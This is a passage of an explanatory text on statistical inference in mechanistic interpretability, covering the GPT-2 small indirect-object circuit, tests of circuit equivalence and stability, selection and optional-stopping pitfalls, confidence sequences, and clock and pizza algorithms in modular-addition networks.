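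## A circuit tested on many prompts in one model

Researchers can run a language model on as many prompts as they like, so much of the research on circuits studies one model in great detail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which it should complete with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They call this task *indirect object identification*, and they generated the sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects.

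### The task and the 26 heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and its attention weights determine how much comes from each. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The circuit for this contains 26 of the 144 heads.

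| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this on to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
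| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used a form of patching that replaces a head's signal along one chosen path with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They measured the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model. When patching a head reduced this difference, they examined what the head attended to and then looked for the earlier heads that influenced it.

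They tested the finished circuit in three ways. First, they checked whether it could do the task alone by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLP layers, the model's other main components, untouched. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Second, they checked whether they had missed anything by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results were close when they removed random sets or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the results differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. Third, they checked whether each head contributed something. Every head changed the result by at least 1%, though some did so only after other heads were removed.

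The backup name movers show why the second test is necessary. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the complete circuit missed it by 0.46. Reproducing the behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

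Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original templates and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. This prediction could easily have failed, and it concerned sentences outside the original templates, so it supports the proposed mechanism better than more prompts from those templates would. They note that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

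### Stricter tests of the same circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned similar criteria into formal tests. They describe a circuit by its *edges*, the connections between components, and ask three things of an ideal one:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60% with their tolerance).
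- *Independence:* once the circuit is disabled, the rest of the model should produce scores that are statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- *Minimality:* removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers had added at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning that a compiler had written a known algorithm into the network's weights.

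| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | unclear |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main text calls that circuit minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges were significant.

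A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant difference or relationship. It is therefore more likely to pass on a small dataset, where real effects are harder to detect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real effect. The induction circuit's dataset had 40 text sequences, so the circuit may have passed independence partly because the test was weak. With enough prompts, a circuit could instead fail because of a trivial imperfection. The indirect-object circuit failed equivalence, but its imperfection was not trivial, since it outscored the full model on only 24% of prompts.

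The circuit did much better against random alternatives. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits of a given size and tested whether the proposed one reproduced the model's scores more closely than at least 90% of circuits of that size would. To pass a binomial test at the 5% level, it had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. However, about a fifth of its own edges could be removed with little effect. So Wang and colleagues had found a part of the model that matters for this task, but had not identified exactly which edges belong to it.

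### What a hundred thousand prompts can show

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, and it gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of them. The standard error of this proportion is √(0.993 × 0.007/100,000), or 0.026 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends 0.05 points to either side. The unit is a prompt, and the population is all the sentences that the 15 templates can generate. Sampling error is negligible for that population in this model.

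For a conclusion about English sentences of this kind in general, the unit is the template, and there are 15 templates. If Wang and colleagues had drawn them at random and the circuit had worked in all 15, the one-sided lower bound on the transfer rate would be 0.05^(1/15), or 0.82. Even this bound does not apply, because they wrote the templates themselves and used them to find the circuit.

For a conclusion about language models, the unit is a model, so the sample size is one. Counted as one success out of one, it would give a lower bound of 0.05 on the success rate. But Wang and colleagues found the circuit in that same model, so the number of transfer tests across models is zero. They took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the series. A small set of heads also directly influenced its output, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested more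 complex behaviour. Inference from many prompts in one model is fixed-effect inference, as with the pooled neurons of two monkeys, and covers only the model in the study. Wang and colleagues compare their work to research on model organisms in biology, which is useful beyond one species because other researchers check the findings in other species.

### New prompts from the same templates

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but later methods automate the search. They score every edge by how much the output changes when patching disrupts it, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. An automated search can be repeated on new data to see whether it returns the same circuit.

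In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied three models and three tasks, including indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement, repeated the circuit search each time and compared the resulting circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The index averaged 0.56 across all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size have 72% of their edges in common. GPT-2 small gave more consistent circuits than the two Llama models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8.

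Part of this variation comes from the prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to only about 5% of the mean. But exact measurement is slow, so researchers normally estimate the effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded the mean. The search then uses a cut-off score to decide whether to keep each edge. If many edges have scores close to the cut-off, small errors are enough to move some of them in or out of the circuit.

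Méloux and colleagues found more consistent circuits with entirely new datasets and paraphrased prompts, with indices of 0.79 and 0.80, than with resampling. This is hard to explain, because I would expect new data to disturb the search at least as much as a resample of the old data. They take the result as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in meaning, but the procedures may also have differed in some other way, such as the amount of distinct data in each set.

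Better scoring can reduce the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher introduce a method that follows how each edge's activity changes as the input moves gradually from one prompt to another. When they ran it on four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same template, the circuits overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and often more. At least some of the variation between samples is therefore measurement noise, which more prompts can also reduce.

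### New templates and new variants

Differences between templates are not noise of this kind. Wu and colleagues also identified a circuit for each individual prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small model. On all three of their tasks, including indirect object identification, the circuits differed between templates. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in unlimited ways.

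If a model uses different circuits for different templates, a search that averages over templates may return a mixture of those circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the circuit for addition was useless for tracking which object is in which box, and the circuit for boxes did little for addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour on both about as well as the separate circuits did, so anyone who didn't know about the mixture would have taken it for a single mechanism.

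Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. For indirect object identification, they wrote seven variants that differed in complexity (three people instead of two, for example), grammar or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the tested variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models.

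| | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Indirect object identification, three models (21 pairs) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small (7 pairs) | 0 | 6 | 1 |

When each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. In GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found their circuit, 6 of 14 succeeded. A binomial interval is not justified for these counts, because the same variant appears in several pairs and Rai and colleagues chose the variants themselves.

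Transfer in only one direction does not necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, plus some extra parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and four of them come from the indirect-object task. Even for these seven pairs, a failure means a detectable shortfall, which could be modest.

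### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model has to continue a sequence of words it has already seen. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, three for each combination of model and word frequency.

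The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but the edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. To check that their method could detect real specialisation, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found two different circuits. In the Pythia models, the method would usually have detected an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

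I don't think this conflicts with the failed transfers between variants. Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompt but not its structure, while Rai and colleagues changed the grammar or the number of people, which could well require different processing. Both groups tested whether one circuit could perform the other's function, which is more informative than comparing edges. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, so overlap did not predict whether a pair would transfer in one direction or both.

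### Thousands of ways to run the analysis

A circuit search also depends on choices unrelated to the prompts, such as how to disable an edge, how to measure the effect and how many edges to keep. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much these choices matter for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The practical motive was that European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, so two competent analysts should reach compatible descriptions of the same system.

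Mahale preregistered 18,480 combinations of settings, all from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations, and 8,279 of those produced no circuit under the rule for choosing circuit size. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common a small one in the late layers.

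These figures exaggerate how much analysts would disagree about the mechanism. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit with 10 edges cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000. Such pairs make up 18% of comparisons, which helps explain why the median overlap was only 4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still high for a question as basic as where in the model the circuit lies. The rate for random circuits of matching size was 38.2%.

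Mahale also asked whether these circuits were interchangeable, like those of Makou and colleagues, and concluded that they were not. The evidence was a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, which is close to zero. Kappa measures how often two circuits are right or wrong on the same prompts, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. But the smallest circuits were right about half the time, the same as guessing between two names, and comparing circuits that fail at the task can't show whether the model has one mechanism or several. The largest circuits reached 95% accuracy, and a low kappa among them means only that their few errors fell on different prompts. A better test would keep only the circuits that perform the task and check whether each can replace the others.

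Mahale calculated no p-values across the combinations, because a designed grid of settings is not a random sample from a population. The 73.2% describes this grid and would change with different settings.

### Selecting the candidate that worked

An analyst who tries many settings, heads or circuits and reports the most successful one is also likely to overstate how well it transfers. Suppose a group independently tests 20 candidate mechanisms, each with a true transfer rate of one half. Each candidate passes five tests out of five with probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 0.47. The group could report "5/5" for that candidate, and readers who apply the usual lower bound of 0.55 would overestimate its transfer rate.

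With 144 candidate heads, as in GPT-2 small, there is a 99% chance that at least one would have a perfect score, and on average four or five would.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each is allowed 0.25% instead of 5%, and the lower bound after five successes out of five drops from 0.55 to 0.0025^(1/5), or 0.30. To show that the selected mechanism transfers more often than not, the group needs nine successes in a row instead of five, or twelve if there are 144 candidates. Shi and colleagues used this correction when they tested every edge of a circuit for minimality.

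Alternatively, the group can choose its candidate on one set of tests and then run new tests on that candidate alone. A mechanism with a pass rate of one half that was lucky the first time has a 1/32 chance of passing five new tests, because the new results played no part in its selection. This is usually the better choice when new tests are easy to run, as they are for prompts. When the unit is a model, new tests may be impractical or impossible, which leaves a correction as the only option. Either way, readers can't judge a "5/5" result if the report mentions only the winner and not how many candidates there were.

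Selection is a minor problem for the heads of the indirect-object circuit, at least for conclusions about the original templates. Wang and colleagues measured each head on many prompts, and a head with no effect is very unlikely to show a large average effect over hundreds of them. More prompts do not help with the choice of analysis. Of Mahale's circuits, 48% lay mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones, so an analyst who preferred either result could find many defensible settings that produce it.

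### Looking before the tests are finished

The binomial bounds also assume that the number of tests did not depend on the results. But researchers often check after 100 prompts, then stop if the result looks convincing or continue if it doesn't. This practice, called *optional stopping*, makes a convincing result more likely to occur by chance, because each check is another opportunity to get one.

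Suppose again that the true transfer rate is one half, and that a group will announce a rate above one half as soon as a one-sided 5% test is significant. After five tests, this requires five successes, which happens with probability 3.1%. If the group falls short, it runs three more tests and checks again, this time needing seven successes out of eight. If it falls short again, it runs another three and needs nine out of eleven. Each check on its own has an error probability below 4%, but the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 6.3%. This chance grows with more checks. With ten equally spaced checks on an average over many prompts, a two-sided 5% test gives a false positive about 19% of the time, and a group that can keep checking indefinitely will eventually get one.

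A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving an interval after every test, with at least a 95% probability that *all* of the intervals contain the true value. Researchers can then check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this method to interpretability experiments.

The method begins by stating exactly what the experiment estimates, the *estimand*. A researcher specifies a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score over both distributions:

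θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π.

For the indirect-object task, each input is a pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted so that it no longer points to the right name. The intervention runs the model on the corrupted prompt but copies in the activity of chosen heads from the clean run. With g for the logit difference, the score is the share of the clean behaviour that this restores:

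Y = (g_patched − g_corrupted)/(g_clean − g_corrupted), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

The choice of Π can matter more than the number of tests. In one of Asiaee's experiments on a network that recognises handwritten digits, a compressed version of the network agreed with the original 99% of the time when the intervention swapped about a tenth of its remaining units, and 69% of the time when it swapped half. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different quantities because they use different choices of Π.

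### Hoeffding bounds and bets

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an interval for the average of any score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true one. For a half-width ε, this requires n to be at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, that is 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests.

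To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The interval after n tests may be wrong with probability at most 6δ/(π²n²), where δ = 0.05, and these probabilities add up to δ over all n ≥ 1. Each interval therefore has to be wider, and a half-width of 0.05 takes about 4,170 tests, between five and six times as many as with a single check.

Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of how much the scores vary, so it wastes data when nearly all of them are close to 1. The alternative is a sequence based on betting. To test whether the true average could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against it. Before each test the gambler chooses a stake λ, and the score Y then multiplies the capital by

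1 + λ(Y − m).

If m is the true average, these bets are fair, so no strategy can make the capital grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore reject m at the 5% level if the capital reaches 20, no matter when that happens. The confidence sequence consists of the values of m that the researcher has not yet rejected.

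Suppose every score is 1 and the gambler bets against an average of 0.9. Asiaee limits λ to one half, so the capital grows by at most 5% per test and needs at least 62 tests to reach 20. If the gambler could choose λ = 1/0.9, each score of 1 would multiply the capital by 1/0.9, and a single score of 0 would lose all of it. The capital would then reach 20 after 29 tests. A perfect run needs the same number of tests to show a transfer rate of at least 0.9, because (1/0.9)^n ≥ 20 and 0.9^n ≤ 0.05 are the same condition. The bound for a perfect run is therefore equivalent to betting everything on there being no failures. A group that plans to give up at the first failure can check after every test without needing more tests.

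### Results on the indirect-object circuit

Asiaee tested circuits for this task in GPT-2 small with 3 to 13 heads, at most half of the original 26. Asiaee ran up to 2,000 tests on each circuit, and the table shows how many it took to establish that the average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | At least 0.90, Hoeffding | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
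|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not within 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not within 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding intervals extended 0.07 to either side of the estimate and the betting intervals about 0.005.

The three-head circuit consists of name movers, and restoring them recovers 96% of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers and lost only 5% of it. Both results can be right because the interventions differ. The name movers write the answer to the output, so copying their activity from the clean run also copies the answer, whichever heads computed it. When the name movers are disabled, backup heads write the answer instead. The high recovery score is therefore little evidence about the heads that detect the repeated name, and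 a narrower interval around the score would not change that. Asiaee makes the same distinction in general terms, noting that the method shows how precisely an experiment has estimated its chosen quantity, but not whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

About a hundred prompts were enough to show that average recovery in GPT-2 small is at least 0.90. Each circuit received 2,000 tests, and a group could use the same number to run a hundred prompts on each of twenty models.

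## Modular addition in repeatedly trained networks

Researchers studying GPT-2 small can use many prompts but have only one trained network. A network that only adds two numbers is small enough to train repeatedly from different random starting points, which gives researchers a sample of networks.

*Modular addition* wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and gives a score (the logit) to each of the 113 possible answers c. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it memorised those answers early. It learned to answer the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the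 data, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, let w_k = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, places a and b on a circle by storing cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer add the two angles, x = w_k a and y = w_k b. They use the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and its counterpart for the sine, which need only products of the stored values.
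3. The output weights give each candidate c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum.

On one circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong answers. With k = 14, the wave peaks every 113/14 ≈ 8.07 numbers, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds the scores from five such *frequencies* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

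The researchers looked for this algorithm at each stage of the network. The embedding contained only six substantial frequencies, and later stages used five of them. A weighted sum of the five predicted waves explained 95% of the variance in the logits. A single-frequency formula explained more than 85% of the variance in the activity of each of 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, and replacing those neurons' activity with the formula left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance or below, while removing all the others lowered the *loss*, a measure of error, by 70%.

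### Checking every input

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test the network on all of them. If it gets every one right, its accuracy is exactly 100%. A perfect score on a random sample of the same size from a larger set would only show, with 95% confidence, that the accuracy is at least 99.97%. The 95% of variance explained also describes this network over its whole input set, so it has no sampling error.

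Like testing every input, a mathematical proof about a network's behaviour removes sampling error, and it can do so even when there are too many inputs to test. But neither method gives any information about the network that different starting weights would have produced. For that question, each training run counts as one observation, and so far the sample contains only the network in which the researchers found the mechanism.

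Checking every input also settles only the question that the researchers asked. A network that always gives the correct answer could be using any algorithm that does so, and a formula that fits well over all inputs may still fit worse than one that nobody has tried.

### Thirty-one more networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four more *seeds*, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. All four networks used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between runs.

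Training runs with different random seeds fit the assumptions of the binomial model better than monkeys or language models do. The random choices in each run are independent of those in the others, so the runs are a random sample from a clearly defined population, the networks that this training recipe produces. Four successes out of four therefore give a valid 95% lower confidence bound of 0.05^(1/4), or 0.47, on the transfer rate.

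Nanda and colleagues also analysed 27 networks from other set-ups. Six had different amounts of training data, five had two layers, and ten used a modulus of 53 or 109. The last six had *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, in place of *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights. They conclude that every network that had weight decay and learned the task used some variation of the algorithm. That makes 25 successes out of 25, excluding the original network. The lower bound would be 0.89 if the 25 were a random sample, but the researchers chose the set-ups, so only the bound of 0.47 for the original recipe has a clear meaning.

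The count also depends on what qualifies as a "variation". The predicted waves explained between 64% and 99% of the logit variance in each of the 27 networks. If the threshold had been 90%, 16 of the 21 networks with weight decay would have qualified, and none of the six with dropout. The lowest value, 64%, came from a network with weight decay. Choosing a threshold before the analysis would have made "every" a more definite claim.

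### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five items, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether one algorithm covers all such tasks.

Chughtai and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses matrices instead of angles. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm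 is a special case. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer for any finite group, but testing whether trained networks follow it requires experiments.

They trained 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures, and report that all of them used the algorithm. They call this *weak universality*, because every network draws on the same family of circuits. *Strong universality* would mean that networks trained in the same way learn the same circuits, so two seeds with different representations are enough to refute it. That claim failed. In 50 further runs with reorderings of five items, most networks learned two representations, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied.

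The six-dimensional representation, one of six that these networks could have learned, appeared in none of the 50 runs. Since the seeds are a random sample, the exact method gives an upper bound on its frequency of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Chughtai and colleagues can say that it is uncommon under this training recipe, but not that it never occurs.

The evidence for weak universality consists of averages over four seeds, which are a poor basis for a claim about every network. Transformers that learned addition modulo 118 had an average loss of about 0.0000002, which rose to 0.255 when the researchers kept only the parts that the algorithm uses. That is far better than guessing, which would give 4.8, but the average doesn't show whether the loss rose slightly in all four networks or sharply in one.

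### A rival account of the same task

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues for reorderings of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They argue that the network sorts the reorderings into classes called *cosets* rather than multiplying matrices. One coset, for example, contains all the reorderings that send item 1 to position 5.

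A typical neuron adds one number that depends on the first reordering to another that depends on the second. After training, these numbers cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to a certain class. Each such neuron indicates whether the result meets a condition, such as sending item 1 to position 5. For five items there are 25 conditions of this form, and knowing which ones hold identifies one reordering out of 120. Other neurons indicate whether an even or odd number of swaps produces the result. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons of this kind.

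The two accounts agree about the even-or-odd neurons, which correspond to one of Chughtai and colleagues' representations, and they predict similar measurements for many of the other neurons. A function that depends only on where a reordering sends item 1 is a constant plus a combination of entries from the matrices of the "standard" representation. A network that sorts by cosets would therefore also show the standard representation in its embeddings. This is the representation that the 50 networks most often learned alongside the even-or-odd one.

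More seeds can't settle a disagreement like this if both accounts predict the same measurement, because each new network that shows it supports them equally. Researchers need an experiment for which the accounts predict different results, and Stander and colleagues ran causal tests of specific properties of their circuit. Until such a test decides between the accounts, the 16 of Chughtai and colleagues' 56 networks that have five or six items are evidence for a pattern in the weights that they all share, and weaker evidence for matrix multiplication.

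### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for networks that perform modular addition in another way. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the *clock*. Its second step multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention makes this easy because an attention head multiplies its attention weights by the information it moves. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed at a constant, and found what they call the *pizza* algorithm.

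A pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, and it can do that with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The method is weakest when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

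- *clock:* cos(w_k(a + b − c))
- *pizza:* |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. The network with constant attention showed this dependence clearly, and a standard one did not. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

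They calculated these percentages over every input and every possible answer, so there was no sampling error. Even so, 75% could have seemed like a decent fit if nobody had thought of the pizza formula. In a network that followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 81% of the variance (the squared correlation between the formulas is 8/π²). Four of Nanda and colleagues' 27 additional networks had a fit below 81%, so for those networks the fit to the logits can't identify the algorithm.

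Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, each with an "attention rate" drawn at random between 0 (constant attention) and 1 (normal attention). Networks with low rates mostly learned pizzas, and those with high rates mostly learned clocks. In wider networks, clocks became the more common result only at a higher rate. At a width of 1,024, eight times the usual width in these experiments, they found a pizza in a network with normal attention "after several tries".

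Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that Zhong and colleagues classified as circular. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. They don't report the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these percentages. Their criterion was also strict, because it required the four main directions of variation in the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly. A network that mixed two circles in one direction would fail even if it used both circles to add.

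### "Every network" and "most networks"

Networks that use the pizza algorithm refute the claim that every network trained on modular addition uses the clock algorithm. This holds even though Zhong and colleagues changed the architecture to find the pizza algorithm, and needed several tries to find it in a network with normal attention. Searching until an example turns up biases an estimate of how common such networks are, but doesn't make the counterexample less valid.

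A counterexample must belong to the population in the claim, however. A network with constant attention doesn't contradict a claim about networks with normal attention. Even the wide pizza network differed from Nanda and colleagues' recipe in width, modulus, weight decay and amount of training data. The claim that every network this recipe produces uses the clock therefore has no known counterexample, though the evidence for it is five networks, including the one that suggested it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the analysis of grokked networks as recovering "the learned algorithm". The singular is reasonable for this recipe but too strong for modular addition in general.

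A claim about most networks is more robust than a claim about all of them, because one failure only lowers the estimated success rate. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next network succeeds is 86% after five successes and 75% after five successes and one failure. The claim is also harder to state, because "most" refers to a share of a population, which has to be specified. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the share of networks that use the clock depends on the distribution from which they drew the attention rate. With the distribution they chose, at most about a third of the one-layer networks met their criterion for a clock, so "most networks use the clock" is not supported even there.

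A counterexample must also be sound, meaning that the mechanism is absent and the test did not just miss it. Suppose that after five successes, the claim that all networks have the mechanism has a probability of 0.40. The remaining 0.60 is on the alternative that networks have it at some unknown rate, with a uniform prior on that rate before the five successes. A sixth network then fails a test that misses the mechanism in 5% of the networks that have it but never gives a false positive. The probability of the universal claim falls to 0.15, and only a test with perfect sensitivity would reduce it to zero. Zhong and colleagues' counterexample is sound because they identified the algorithm that the network used in place of the clock, in addition to reporting that the clock formula fitted poorly.

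### A description that covers both

A universal claim can also survive if researchers describe the mechanism more broadly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents clocks and pizzas as versions of an approximate *Chinese remainder theorem*. In the exact theorem, a number's remainders after division by several suitable divisors determine the number within a certain range. A remainder of 2 after division by 3, for example, leaves 2, 5, 8 and so on as candidates, and a second remainder narrows the list.

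A prime such as 59 has no divisors that would split its numbers into equal classes, but a group of neurons with frequency 15 splits them approximately. The group responds to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so if it favours one number, it also favours those 4 higher and 4 lower. Several groups with different frequencies together single out the one candidate they all favour. The work shows this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks and in a clock network. When the inputs are suitably relabelled, the pizza neurons look the same as simpler neurons.

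On this description the pizza is no longer a counterexample. But the broader claim is also a weaker prediction, because it holds whether or not a network's scores depend on the difference between a and b. Whether a clock and a pizza count as the same mechanism depends on how much detail the definition includes. The same question arises for attention heads in language models. Researchers should choose the level of detail before they count successes, because otherwise they can protect any universal claim by making it vaguer after each failure.

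### A prior for "always"

Under a uniform prior on the success rate p, a run of successes does not raise the probability that a mechanism is universal, because the prior gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 1. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next test succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula called the *rule of succession* and usually credited to Laplace. It is the average of p^(n + 1) over all rates p, which is 1/(n + 2), divided by the average of p^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The same calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + N + 1) that the next N tests all succeed. After five successes, the probability of success in all of the next 100 networks is only 6/106, or about 6%.

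Anyone who takes the universal claim seriously has to give it a prior probability π of its own and spread the remaining 1 − π over the other rates. If the claim is true, n successes are certain. If it is false and the rate is uniform, they have probability 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of the universal claim:

π / (π + (1 − π)/(n + 1)).

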